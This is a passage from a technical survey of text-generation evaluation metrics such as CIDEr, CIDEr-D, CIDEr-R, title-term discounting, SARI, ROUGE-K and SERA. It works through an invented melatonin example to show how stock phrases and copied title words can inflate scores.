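We can score the melatonin example by hand with invented weights that match the frequencies in the table above. Every content term, including "fall", "asleep" and "sooner", has a weight of 4. The words "study", "examined", "effect", "test", "whether", "taking" and "helps" have a weight of 1, and all others have 0.

Reference A, "the study examined the effect of melatonin on sleep onset in adolescents", has four words with a weight of 4 and three with a weight of 1, so its squared length is 4 × 16 + 3 × 1 = 67. Candidate 1, the false sentence about exercise and blood pressure, also has a squared length of 67. The two sentences share "study", "examined" and "effect", which each add 1 to the dot product, so the similarity is 3/67, or 0.04.

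Candidate 2, "here we test whether taking melatonin helps adolescents to fall asleep sooner", has a squared length of 84. It shares "melatonin" and "adolescents" with the reference, and each adds 4 × 4 = 16 to the dot product. The similarity is 32/√(67 × 84), or 0.43.

The true sentence now scores about ten times as high as the false one, whereas on ROUGE-1 it scored a quarter as high. CIDEr multiplies a matching word's weight in one vector by its weight in the other, so "melatonin" contributes 16 times as much as "study". The result doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. If "test", "whether", "taking" and "helps" also had a weight of 4, Candidate 2 would still score 0.33. Both of Candidate 2's matching words also appear in the paper's title, where any system could find them, but idf weights don't reflect that.

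Single words make up a quarter of the CIDEr score. Candidate 2 has no matching n-gram of two words or more, so its full score is 0.43/4, or 0.11. Candidate 1 has five matching bigrams, four matching trigrams and three matching four-word sequences, all from "the study examined the effect of". Candidate 1's full score depends on how rare these n-grams are.

Suppose a stock phrase of two to four words has a weight equal to its number of words, and any phrase containing a content term has a weight of 6. The four-word phrase "the study examined the" would then have a weight of 4, meaning that about one reference in 55 contains it. The table also includes the fragment "the study examined the effect of" on its own.

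| Length of n-gram | Candidate 1 (false) | Fragment alone | Candidate 2 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 2 words | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 words | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 words | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0 |
| CIDEr (average) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

With these weights, Candidate 1 again scores about the same as Candidate 2 (0.114 to 0.107). If every stock phrase had a weight of 2 regardless of length, Candidate 1 would score 0.06, and Candidate 2, the true sentence, would lead by less than two to one. In both cases, the true sentence loses the ten-to-one advantage it had on single words.

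The fragment scores three times as high as the true sentence although it names no treatment, outcome or population. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the candidate's vector, and the fragment's vector is short because the fragment contains no rare phrases. A candidate that leaves out the content terms therefore scores better than one that gets them wrong. When Rennie and colleagues trained a captioning model on CIDEr, the fragment "with a" drove up scores, probably for the same reason.

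### What CIDEr-D changes

Vedantam and colleagues expected developers to exploit weaknesses like this, so they also published a modified version, CIDEr-D. It is the version that the COCO caption server uses and usually what later papers mean by "CIDEr". It differs in four ways:

- It does not stem words, so a candidate must use the right form of each word.
- It clips repeated n-grams, as BLEU does.
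- It multiplies each similarity by a length penalty, e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between candidate and reference. A difference of three words costs 12% of the score, six words cost 39%, and twelve words cost 86%.
- It multiplies the result by 10, to bring it closer to the range of other metrics.

The length penalty lowers the fragment's score from 0.33 to 0.20, or 2.0 after multiplying by 10. Candidate 2 has the same length as the reference, so its score stays at 0.11, or 1.1, which is still lower than the fragment's. This calculation uses plain counts for term frequency, like the code in RL4LMs, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The formula in Vedantam and colleagues' paper divides each count by the number of n-grams in the sentence. Combined with clipping, this would lower the fragment's score to about 0.08, just below Candidate 2's.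 Two implementations of CIDEr-D could therefore rank the same pair of texts differently.

The factor of 10 can also mislead readers. *Be Concise and Precise* (2019), which applies CIDEr to short descriptions of entities such as people and places, notes that the maximum score is 10. Many papers multiply scores by another 100, so a captioning model with a reported score of 106.3 has 1.063 out of 10. The human captions that Chen and colleagues scored against five others got 0.854, less than a tenth of the maximum.

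### Agreement with human judgments

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on 1,000 photographs and 500 clip-art scenes, collecting 50 human captions for each image. They showed online workers a reference caption and two candidates, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. They used 48 references per image and three workers per question. The winner was the candidate workers chose for most of the references, and they counted a metric as correct if it gave the winner the higher score.

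CIDEr was correct for 84% of pairs in each set, the best result of any metric. The table breaks down the results on the photographs by type of pair.

| Metric | Two correct human captions | One human caption for this photo, one for another photo | One human, one machine | Two machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 64.8% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 63.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 66.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 64.4% |
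| METEOR | 65.2% | 99.3% | 96.4% | 67.7% |
| CIDEr | 71.8% | 99.7% | 92.1% | 72.2% |

The gain was largest where the two captions were hardest to tell apart. CIDEr was the worst of the four metrics at telling human captions from machine ones. Removing the idf weights lowered its accuracy considerably, which is the most direct evidence that the weighting helps.

The second column is the closest equivalent to Candidate 1, because the wrong caption is good English about a different picture. Every metric, including BLEU, gets nearly all these pairs right, so the problem in the melatonin example comes partly from the conditions. These captions had 48 references each and few set phrases that would fit any photo, whereas a scientific sentence usually has one reference and shares its opening with many others. In a pilot study with 179 pairs, ROUGE-1 was 63% accurate with one reference and 77% accurate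 with five.

Even with many references, the test measures resemblance to what most people write. Vedantam and colleagues found that this often differs from what people prefer. In their study, workers asked to choose the better caption instead of the more similar one often favored longer sentences.

### Why common words still pay

In the earlier example with 20 possible treatments, "patients" scored twice as high as a random treatment even when words were weighted by rarity. The derivation below, which is not from the CIDEr paper, extends that result to words of any frequency. It covers a one-word candidate whose word occurs in a share p of the references, and assumes that every reference vector has the same length R.

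The word's weight is ln(1/p). If the reference contains the word, the top part of the cosine formula is the square of this weight, and the bottom part is the weight times R. The score is then ln(1/p)/R. This happens with probability p, and otherwise the score is 0. The expected score is therefore

p × ln(1/p) / R

| Share of references with the word (p) | Weight, ln(1/p) | Expected credit, p × ln(1/p) |
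|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.007 |
| 5% (one treatment in 20) | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 37% | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 60% ("patients") | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The expected credit peaks where p is 1/e, or about 37%, so the best blind guess is a word that about a third of the references contain, such as "study" in the invented collection. Without weights, the expected credit would be proportional to p, and the best guess would be the most common word. The weighting thus takes the reward away from function words and gives much of it to the field's general vocabulary.

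In candidates with more than one word, as most have, a correct rare word raises the score more than a correct common one because its weight counts twice in the numerator. But a wrong rare word also lowers the score more, because it adds more to the length of the candidate's vector, which reduces the credit for every other word. Suppose a candidate has the same squared length as Candidate 1, and on average 30% of that squared weight matches the reference. Adding a treatment with a 1-in-20 chance of being right lowers the expected score on single words by 4%, while adding "patients" raises it by 0.6%. Guessing the treatment at random raises the expected score only if less than about 10% of the rest of the sentence matches.

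The French example from Babych and Hartley shows this drawback in real output. Some of Systran's wrong words were unusual, such as "undertaking" and "tread", where Candide had "company" and "path". Systran's weighted precision was 0.74 and Candide's was 0.93, although Systran had better recall and kept more of the important information.

The derivation also fits tests in which Caglayan and colleagues submitted the same sentence for every input. CIDEr always gave that sentence some credit, but less than the other metrics did.

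### The weights depend on the collection

The same candidate and reference can have different CIDEr scores in different test sets, because the document frequencies usually come from the references in the set being scored. The RL4LMs code computes them this way. If the set contains only one item, every n-gram in its references occurs in 100% of the collection, so every weight is log 1 = 0 and even a perfect candidate scores 0.

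For scientific text, the mix of fields in the test set matters most. "Patients" might occur in 60% of the references in a medical test set, which gives it a weight of 0.51. If medicine makes up 5% of a larger set and the other fields never use the word, it occurs in 3% of the references and its weight rises to 3.5. A system can easily tell that a paper is medical, so it can still expect a match 60% of the time. By the formula above, using the word then earns seven times as much as a random guess among 20 treatments, compared with twice as much in the medical set. Mixing fields therefore restores most of the advantage that the weighting removed.

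A narrow collection has the opposite problem. In a test set of papers about sleep, CIDEr would give "sleep" almost no weight and "melatonin" only a little more.

The RL4LMs code also gives the maximum weight to words that appear in none of the references, because it treats them as if they occurred once. If "fall", "asleep" and "sooner" appeared in none of 1,000 references, each would have a weight of 6.9, and Candidate 2's similarity on single words would drop from 0.43 to 0.29. A correct paraphrase in plain words therefore lowers the score more when those words appear in none of the references than when they are common.

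Rare tokens in the reference can also dominate the score. Suppose Reference A ended with "in 47 adolescents" and no other reference contained the number 47. The number would account for 42% of the squared length of the reference's vector. A candidate consisting only of "47" would have a single-word similarity of 0.64, higher than Candidate 2's. A typing error or unusual spelling in the reference would also take up a large share of the vector, but no sensible candidate would match it. Idf weights words by rarity, and rare words are often but not always informative.

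### Long texts and single references

CIDEr-D's length penalty suits captions of about ten words. Oliveira dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, tested the metric on descriptions that Brazilian organizations and individuals had posted with their Instagram photos for people with impaired vision. These descriptions average 37.8 words, with a standard deviation of 26.8, while COCO captions average 10.5 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Each Instagram photo also has only one description.

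The length penalty depends on the difference in word count, regardless of how long the reference is. A 90-word candidate loses 75% of its score against a 100-word reference, and so does a 20-word candidate against a 10-word reference. Scientific text often has lengths like these, and a correct 12-word summary would lose 90% of its score against a 25-word reference.

Models trained with CIDEr-D as the reward learned to reach the expected length by repeating words. One model trained on single long references described a photo as "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror".

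Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues replaced the penalty with two others in a metric they call CIDEr-R. One is e^(−d²/r²), where r is the length of the reference, so the 90-word candidate would lose only 1%. The other, a repetition penalty, lowers the score when the candidate uses a word more or less often than the reference does. They searched over settings and found that the repetition penalty should have 80% of the weight.

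CIDEr-R modestly improved agreement with people. On the photographs that Vedantam and colleagues had collected, it was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than CIDEr-D at choosing between two machine captions with one reference. Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues also wrote 15 difficult cases, each with a reference, a correct caption and an incorrect one. CIDEr-R and METEOR each scored the correct caption higher in 4 cases, CIDEr-D and ROUGE-L in 1 each, BLEU in none, and SPICE in 11.

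In one case, the reference was "A young girl is preparing to blow out her candle." The correct caption changed "preparing" to "about" and scored 452 out of a maximum of 1,000. The incorrect caption changed "girl" to "dog" and scored 537 on both CIDEr-D and CIDEr-R. The correct caption scored lower because its change falls in the middle of the sentence and breaks more of the longer n-grams. CIDEr-R could not correct this because it changes only the penalties, not the n-gram weights.

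## Giving less weight to words already in the title

Candidate 2's high CIDEr score on single words comes from "melatonin" and "adolescents", which are both in the paper's title, "Melatonin and sleep onset in adolescents". A system that writes about a paper nearly always has the title, so it can get this credit without using the rest of the paper.

### Why idf overpays for title words

In the invented collection, "melatonin" has a weight of 4 because few sentences contain it. But the word is common in sentences about papers with "melatonin" in the title. If 80% of those sentences contain it, copying it from the title gives an expected credit of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. That is almost nine times the expected credit of the best guess made without any information about the paper, which is 0.37 by the same calculation.

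Two new candidates show the effect. They describe the same melatonin paper, but the human-written sentence now reports a result:

- **Reference B:** "melatonin shortened sleep onset in adolescents by nineteen minutes"
- **Candidate 3:** "the study examined melatonin and sleep onset in adolescents"
- **Candidate 4:** "adolescents fell asleep nineteen minutes faster with melatonin"

Candidate 3 is a stock opening followed by the exact title. Candidate 4 gives the finding. As before, content terms have a weight of 4, "study" and "examined" have a weight of 1, and all other words have a weight of 0.

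Reference B has seven content terms, for a squared length of 7 × 16 = 112. Candidate 3, which adds nothing to the title, shares four of them and has a squared length of 66, so its single-word score is 64/√(112 × 66), or 0.74. Candidate 4 also shares four, but its score is only 64/112, or 0.57, because "fell", "asleep" and "faster" have no match and raise its squared length to 112.

### The discount

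A *title-term discount* multiplies the weight of every n-gram in the title by a factor λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

weight = λ × tf × idf if the n-gram is in the title, and tf × idf otherwise

The discount applies to both the candidate's vector and the reference's, and the cosine formula stays the same, so an exact copy of the reference still scores 1. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary CIDEr, and setting it to 0 ignores the title's n-grams.

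With λ = 1/4, "melatonin", "sleep", "onset" and "adolescents" each have a weight of 1. Reference B's squared length falls to 4 + 3 × 16 = 52 and Candidate 3's falls to 6. The four matching words now add only 4 to the numerator, so Candidate 3 scores 4/√(52 × 6), or 0.23. Candidate 4's matches on "nineteen" and "minutes" still count in full, so it scores 34/√(52 × 82), or 0.52.

### The published version

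In *CBAG*, Sybrandt and Safro (2020) trained a model to write a biomedical abstract from a title, publication year and keywords. One of their metrics, CIDEr-Title, gives zero weight to any n-gram in the title, which is the discount with λ = 0. They estimated document frequencies from a sample of the training abstracts and scored each generated sentence against the sentences of the human-written abstract.

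Sybrandt and Safro suspected that phrases like "the study examined the" and "we conclude that the" were easy for their model to predict and raised its ROUGE-L and METEOR scores. They wanted a metric that credited only text that a system could not produce trivially. CIDEr-Title therefore gives less weight to stock phrases, through idf, and to words copied from the title, through its title rule.

Their model scored higher on average than the largest version of GPT-2 on every metric, including CIDEr-Title, but GPT-2 was a weak baseline. It had no special training on biomedical abstracts, and about half of its sentences contained very little content, often because they imitated entries in a reference list. Their model also received the paper's keywords, while GPT-2 received only the title. CIDEr-Title gives full credit for copying a keyword that is not in the title, so the keywords gave their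 model a second source of easy matches.

The journal version of *CBAG* (Sybrandt and Safro, 2021) added a small GPT-2 trained on biomedical abstracts, which scored almost the same as the paper's own model. One of the GPT-2 abstracts soon began repeating "the nanostructures are fabricated by a nanostructures", but the metrics score one sentence at a time, so they can't penalize a sentence for repeating an earlier one. Neither version of the paper compares CIDEr-Title with human ratings, so there is no direct evidence that it identifies better abstracts.

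One of Sybrandt and Safro's examples also raises doubts about how much the model adds to the title. They report that "multiple imaging modalities" and "multiscale substrates" are in both the generated and the human abstract of one paper, but not in its title. In the texts they print, the first phrase occurs only in the generated abstract and the second only in the human one. The two abstracts do share some words that are not in the title, including "cells", "tissue", "information" and "precisely", but these would suit thousands of papers in cell biology.

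### How strong the discount should be

Sybrandt and Safro present only λ = 0. A more principled choice would depend on how often a title word recurs in text about the same paper. If a share q of such texts repeat the word, its equivalent of idf is ln(1/q). For q = 80% this is 0.22, so a word with an idf of 4 would need a λ of about 0.06. If q were 37%, the same word would need a λ of 1/4. Developers could estimate q by counting repeated title words in a large set of papers and references. It would probably differ between citation sentences and abstracts.

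But a low λ makes it cheap to write about the wrong paper, because title words also show whether a sentence is on the right topic. Consider the sentence "exercise shortened hospital stays in adults by nineteen minutes". It shares "shortened", "nineteen" and "minutes" with Reference B but has the wrong treatment, outcome and age group. These are the single-word scores:

| λ | Candidate 3 (repeats the title) | Candidate 4 (gives the finding) | Exercise sentence (wrong paper) |
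|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3/4 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1/2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 1/4 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Candidate 4 beats Candidate 3 only if λ is below 0.590, and it beats the exercise sentence only if λ is above 0.595, so no value of λ ranks it first. The exercise sentence is contrived, since a system with access to the result "nineteen minutes" will usually have access to the topic too. But Luu and colleagues' retrieval system did return fluent sentences about other papers, so a metric for citation sentences needs a way to detect them.

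### Which n-grams count as title terms

Unlike a single word, a longer n-gram can be partly in the title. CIDEr-Title discounts an n-gram only if the whole n-gram appears there. It discounts three of the eight bigrams in Reference B: "sleep onset", "onset in" and "in adolescents". A stricter rule that discounted any n-gram containing a title word would cover six, leaving only "by nineteen" and "nineteen minutes".

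The stricter rule discounts too much, including "melatonin shortened", which is part of the finding. It also discounts phrases that share only a function word with the title, such as "in mice", unless the developer exempts function words.

The looser rule can still give full weight to a stock phrase that contains a title term. "Effect of melatonin" is not in the title, so it keeps its full weight, which is high because few texts in the collection contain the phrase. A system can produce it by inserting a title word into a standard phrase. Discounting n-grams made up entirely of title words and common words would fix this, but it would also discount "no effect of melatonin", which states a result.

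### Metrics that compare the output with the input

Researchers in two neighboring fields had already dealt with systems that copy their input. In text simplification, where a system rewrites a difficult sentence in plainer words, an unchanged sentence can get a high BLEU score because the reference keeps much of the original. *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification* (Xu, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) introduced SARI, which compares the output with both the input and the references. SARI gives separate scores for the n-grams the system added, kept and deleted, then averages the three. An added n-gram counts in the system's favor only if it is in a reference and not in the input.

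The first two scores are easy to calculate for the melatonin example, with the title as the input. Each is an F-score over single words:

| Sentence | Words added to the title | Words kept from the title |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 3 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Candidate 4 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Exercise sentence | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Neither column alone ranks Candidate 4 first, but together they show what is wrong with the other two sentences. Candidate 3 adds nothing useful, and the exercise sentence drops the paper's topic. Averaging the scores, as SARI does, hides this. The deletion score matters less here because a sentence about a paper doesn't particularly need to remove words from the title.

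The metric iBLEU, for paraphrase generation, subtracts a penalty for similarity to the input:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(candidate, reference) − (1 − α) × BLEU(candidate, input)

Candidate 3 has a BLEU of 0.32 against Reference B and 0.59 against the title, so with α = 0.8 its iBLEU is 0.135. Candidate 4 scores 0, because it has no three-word match with either text. Candidate 3 would score below Candidate 4 only if α were under 0.65. Subtracting overlap with the input also suits paraphrasing better than scientific text, because a paraphrase that repeats its input has failed, but a sentence about a melatonin trial ought to mention melatonin. Even an exact copy of Reference B would lose points for mentioning it.

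Researchers can also leave the score unchanged and report copying separately. *Data-driven Summarization of Scientific Articles* (2018) reports ROUGE and METEOR alongside "Overlap", a measure of how much a system copies from its input. Two of the neural models it tests on title generation did much better than a third model, and they also had very high overlap. Seeing both results, readers can decide how much of the improvement to attribute to copying.

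### When overlap with the title is a good sign

Other researchers treat similarity to the title as a merit. *PaperRobot* (2019), which presents a system for drafting biomedical papers, uses METEOR to measure how relevant the generated text is to a given title. *Automatic Generation of Research Objectives and Citation Sentences in Academic Papers* (Maeno, 2021) proposes ROUGE-TITLE, the ROUGE-1 score between a sentence and the paper's title, counting only nouns, adjectives and adverbs. A generated sentence counted as equal to or better than the human-written one if it matched the title at least as well, and 17.5% of the generated sentences stating a paper's objective did so.

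One of Maeno's examples of a good citation sentence cites a paper about engineering and regulating therapeutic proteins. The generated text begins "the most common approach to identify the molecular mechanisms", goes on to protein synthesis, and has no main verb. The only noun, adjective or adverb it seems to share with the paper's title is "protein". The human-written sentence, about messenger RNA, shares none. Maeno had no human ratings and used the title instead, but one shared noun shows only that a sentence is about roughly the right field.

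A title contains much of what belongs in a summary, though. *TLDR* (Cachola, Lo and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciTLDR, a dataset of 5,411 one-sentence summaries of 3,229 computer science papers. The papers' authors wrote some of the summaries, and computer science students wrote the others by condensing peer reviews. In a sample of 76 papers, 86% of the authors' summaries named the subject area, which titles usually do as well, and only 29% gave a result. For the students' summaries, the figures were 91% and 17%. Heavily discounting title words would therefore remove credit for the most common type of information in these summaries.

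Cachola and colleagues also added 20,000 pairs of papers and titles to the training data, so that a model learned to write both titles and summaries. This raised ROUGE-1 from 42.9 to 44.9 for one model working from the abstract, introduction and conclusion. For a second model, human judges found the new summaries more informative for their length, but authors who checked summaries of their own papers rated the two versions equally accurate on 42 papers, the old one more accurate on 10 and the new one more accurate on 12. Copying title words may explain some of the gain in ROUGE, but probably not all of it, because the judges counted types of information instead of matching words.

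SciTLDR also shows why the discount can't extend from the title to the whole paper. More than 90% of the words in the authors' summaries occur somewhere in the paper, so a summary would lose nearly all its credit. The discount makes most sense when the title is the system's main source, as in abstract generation.

### Where the discount fails

The discount works only if the reference adds something to the title. Reference A, "the study examined the effect of melatonin on sleep onset in adolescents", adds only stock phrasing. Discounting its title terms gives "study", "examined" and "effect" a much larger share of the total weight. With λ = 1/4, the single-word score of the false Candidate 1 rises from 0.04 to 0.14, while that of Candidate 2 falls from 0.43 to 0.10. With λ = 0, the fragment "the study examined the effect of" gets a perfect single-word score. For references like this one, the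 discount brings back the problem that idf had reduced, so developers would have to exclude these references or score them without the discount.

Titles that state the finding cause a different problem. One title in Sybrandt and Safro's examples reports that low vitamin D "does not predict statin associated muscle symptoms". The largest GPT-2 returned this title without its first letter, so CIDEr-Title would give the sentence almost no credit. That is fair if the goal is to measure what the system added, but the sentence is also an accurate summary. The other model wrote about patients with "hypervitaminosis d", which means too much vitamin D. If the melatonin paper's title were the same as Reference B, Candidate 4's score at λ = 1/4 would drop from 0.52 to 0.21, although the candidate would be just as true.

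The discount doesn't apply to synonyms of title words. Suppose both Reference B and Candidate 3 used "teenagers" instead of "adolescents". The word isn't in the title, so it would keep its weight of 4, and Candidate 3's score at λ = 1/4 would rise from 0.23 to 0.51 without any new information. The discount also misses other forms of a title word, unless the metric reduces words to their stems.

Giving title words less weight also doesn't increase the penalty for false details. Changing "faster" to "slower" in Candidate 4 would reverse the finding but leave the score at 0.52, because neither word is in Reference B. Changing "nineteen minutes" to "ninety minutes" would lower the score to 0.28. The vaguer but true "several minutes" would score 0.30 if "several" had a weight of 1, so a false number would lower the score only slightly more than leaving the number out.

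The discount can even lower the score of a correct paraphrase. "Sleep latency dropped from 49 to 30 minutes when teenagers took melatonin" reports the same result as Reference B but shares only "sleep", "minutes" and "melatonin" with it, and two of those are title words. If "took" has a weight of 1, the score falls from 0.40 without the discount to 0.25 with λ = 1/4, barely above Candidate 3's 0.23. Real summaries differ about as much. Cachola and colleagues found that the authors' and students' summaries of the same paper shared an average of 15% of their combined vocabulary and 2.5% of their bigrams. For summaries of about 20 words, that is roughly five shared words and one shared bigram. Some of those words will be function words and others title terms, so a discounted score may depend on one or two words.

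## Metrics that count keywords, entities and facts

Idf weights and the title-term discount change how much each n-gram counts, but the score still includes every n-gram. Other metrics drop common n-grams, keep only keywords, or compare search results or named entities. The newest use a language model to read the text.

### Dropping the most common n-grams

The stock-phrase problem is worse in program code. Two unrelated Java programs share many n-grams because the language requires the same keywords and brackets everywhere. Eghbali and Pradel (2022), in *CrystalBLEU*, adapted BLEU to ignore these matches. The *CrystalBLEU* implementation finds the 500 most frequent n-grams of one to four tokens in a large body of programs and excludes them from both the matches and the totals in BLEU's precisions, but otherwise calculates BLEU as usual.

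Eghbali and Pradel tested CrystalBLEU without human ratings, using pairs of programs that do the same thing and pairs that don't. They measured how much higher a metric scores the equivalent pairs, and CrystalBLEU separated the two groups 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and an earlier variant for code. The same test would suit scientific text, with pairs of sentences about the same paper and pairs about different papers.

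The cutoff of 500 comes from work on code. According to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), Eghbali and Pradel recommend between 100 and 1,000 for Java and C++, while *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) used 50. A programming language has a small set of tokens that appear in nearly every file, so a short list covers most of them. Scientific prose has many stock phrases, and most appear in only a small share of papers.

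Suppose the list for a collection of abstracts includes "the", "of", "on", "in", "study", "effect", "the study", "the effect", "effect of" and "the effect of", but not "examined". Against Reference A ("the study examined the effect of melatonin on sleep onset in adolescents"), the precisions of the false Candidate 1 become 1/5, 2/8, 3/9 and 3/9, and its BLEU falls from 0.45 to 0.27. All nine remaining matches contain "examined".

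A longer list would remove those too, but it would not help Candidate 2, "here we test whether taking melatonin helps adolescents to fall asleep sooner". That sentence has no matching bigram, so its unsmoothed score stays at 0 whatever the list contains. Dropping n-grams therefore can't give credit to a true paraphrase, though it can take credit away from a false sentence.

### Keeping only the keywords

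*ROUGE-K* (Takeshita, Ponzetto and Eckert, 2024) measures the share of the reference's keywords that appear in the candidate. A keyword is any n-gram that appears in at least two human summaries of the same paper after stop words are removed. The search for keywords starts with ten-word sequences and works down to single words, so that it finds whole phrases first.

If a paper has only one reference, ROUGE-K uses the paper's title as the second. The keywords are then the terms that the reference shares with the title, which are the same terms that the title-term discount gives less weight. For Reference B, "melatonin shortened sleep onset in adolescents by nineteen minutes", they would be "melatonin" and "sleep onset in adolescents". Candidate 3, which puts a stock opening in front of the title, contains both and gets a perfect score. Candidate 4, which reports the nineteen minutes, contains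 only "melatonin" and gets 1/2. With one reference, ROUGE-K can show that a sentence is on topic, but it gives no credit for a result unless the title states it.

The rule is more reliable with several references, though two summaries can share a stock word such as "propose", which ordinary stop-word lists don't remove. Takeshita and colleagues checked the keywords for 100 SciTLDR summaries and found 13% of them wrong. The error rate was 16% for tf-idf and 21% for TextRank, an older keyword extractor.

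They then scored BART, which they had trained on each dataset's summaries, and Llama 2, which they had only prompted for a one-sentence summary. ScisummNet contains one much longer reference summary for each scientific paper.

| Dataset | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTLDR | BART | 43.9 | 22.3 | 41.4 |
| SciTLDR | Llama 2 (13B) | 36.3 | 14.6 | 44.4 |
| ScisummNet | BART | 50.8 | 47.8 | 69.0 |
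| ScisummNet | Llama 2 (13B) | 46.7 | 25.3 | 69.5 |

On ScisummNet, Llama 2's ROUGE-2 is about half of BART's, but their ROUGE-K is the same. BART had learned the reference writers' phrasing, and much of its lead disappears when the metric counts keywords instead. GPT-4V's figure captions showed a similar pattern, using the authors' words in a different order.

BART still missed more than half of the keywords on SciTLDR, partly because some never appear in the source text. It included 54.5% of the keywords that do appear there and 0.9% of those that don't. A system can hardly guess a term that the paper never uses, so a low ROUGE-K score partly reflects the word choices in the human-written references.

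Takeshita and colleagues compared ROUGE-K with human judgment on pairs of SciTLDR summaries that two versions of BART had written for the same paper. Four computer science graduate students picked the summary in each pair that better captured the important content. ROUGE-K scored their choice higher in 72.2% of pairs, against 61.1% for ROUGE-1, 58.9% for ROUGE-2, 57.8% for BERTScore and 50% for guessing. The result is promising but not conclusive, because the lead over ROUGE-1 is about ten pairs out of roughly 90, and the study included only pairs whose ROUGE-K scores differed, which ruled out ties for ROUGE-K.

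For a paper on Hawaiian spelling, only one of two summaries named the language, yet ROUGE-1 favored the other, 27.5 to 26.1. ROUGE-K detects such omissions. However, it ignores the words around a keyword, so "melatonin delays sleep onset in adolescents" would score as well as a correct statement of the effect. It also favors longer summaries on ScisummNet, where its correlation with length was 0.40, about the same as for ordinary ROUGE.

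### Comparing search results

A paraphrase shares few words with its reference, but the two should lead a search engine to the same papers. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (Cohan and Goharian, 2016) introduces SERA, a metric based on this idea. SERA submits the candidate and the reference as separate queries to an index of biomedical articles and measures the fraction of top results that match. If three of the top five articles match, the score is 0.6. With several references, SERA averages the scores.

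Candidate 1 would retrieve papers on exercise and blood pressure, while Reference A would retrieve papers on melatonin and sleep, so the overlap between the two sets of papers should be close to zero. "Fall asleep sooner" could retrieve some of the same papers as "sleep onset", since both phrases appear in sleep research. The stock opening should have little effect on which papers are retrieved, because nearly every article in the index contains its words.

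Cohan and Goharian tested SERA on 20 biomedical articles with four human summaries each. Nine standard programs, all of which build a summary by selecting existing sentences, produced the candidates. For the human judgment they used the Pyramid method. Annotators list the pieces of content in the human summaries and weight each piece by the number of summaries that contain it, and a candidate's score depends on the total weight it covers. These are the correlations with the Pyramid scores, using F-scores for ROUGE:

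| Metric | Correlation of scores (Pearson) | Correlation of rankings (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| SERA, top 5 articles | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| SERA, top 10 articles | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| SERA, noun phrases only, top 5 articles | 0.86 | 1.00 |

ROUGE-3 has the highest Pearson correlation of any metric tested, and SERA ranks the systems best. SERA's perfect 1.00 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the best of twelve versions, tested on only a handful of systems. The plain version's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when it used ten articles instead of five.

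The good results for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 seem to contradict the argument that longer n-grams favor stock phrases, but they probably reflect the kind of candidates scored. A program that copies sentences from the literature on a paper can't add a conventional opening of its own, and a three-word match is likely to be a technical phrase. A language model that writes new sentences can add such an opening. The weak ROUGE-1 result is harder to explain, because Cohan and Goharian had already removed stop words, and keeping them made little difference.

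Like ROUGE-K, SERA can't detect a reversed finding, because the same topic words would retrieve nearly the same articles. A short sentence also gives SERA few words to search with, so one unusual word can change the whole list of results.

### Entities in titles, proteins and molecules

Entity metrics compare the names of things that two texts mention. Rehman and colleagues used them on generated paper titles, with a program that finds scientific entities in text. They report three main quantities:

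- *source precision*, the share of entities in the generated title that also occur in the abstract
- *target precision*, the share of entities in the generated title that also occur in the authors' title
- *target recall*, the share of entities in the authors' title that also occur in the generated title

Source precision needs no reference, so it can expose invented details even when the authors' title is only one of many good ones. These are the results on computer science papers, in percent:

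| Model | ROUGE-2 | Source precision | Target precision | Target recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, trained on titles | 27.1 | 98.1 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 21.2 | 92.7 | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| LLaMA-3, trained on titles | 21.2 | 79.0 | 57.5 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-3, prompt only | 12.6 | 67.7 | 39.2 | 40.5 |

GPT-3.5 scores 22% lower than PEGASUS on ROUGE-2 but only 1% lower on target precision. As with ROUGE-K, much of the gap between the two models comes from wording.

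Rehman and colleagues found no invented entities in the few LLaMA-3 titles they checked, although the model's source precision suggests that it invents a fifth of its entities. One title in the social science set spelled out two hospital names that the abstract had abbreviated. The researchers judged the expansions correct, but a program searching the abstract for the full names would not find them. Low source precision is therefore a reason to check the output, but it does not prove an error.

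Source precision also can't detect vagueness. "The study examined the effect of" contains no entity that could be wrong, unless the program counts "study" and "effect" as entities, in which case stock words count toward the score again. Target recall does penalize vague text, so the two metrics should be used together. Takeshita and colleagues make the more basic objection that many important terms aren't named entities and that nobody knows how accurate entity finders are on scholarly text.

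Such metrics suit descriptions of proteins and molecules because these often follow templates. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (2025) introduced Bio-Entity BLEU, which extracts the biological entities from both texts and calculates BLEU on the two lists. *QProtFuse* (2026) uses a version that counts single entities and pairs, and reports it next to ROUGE-L so that readers can separate biological content from generic wording. *ProtTeX* (2025) ignores order and divides the number of keywords found in both texts by the number found in either.

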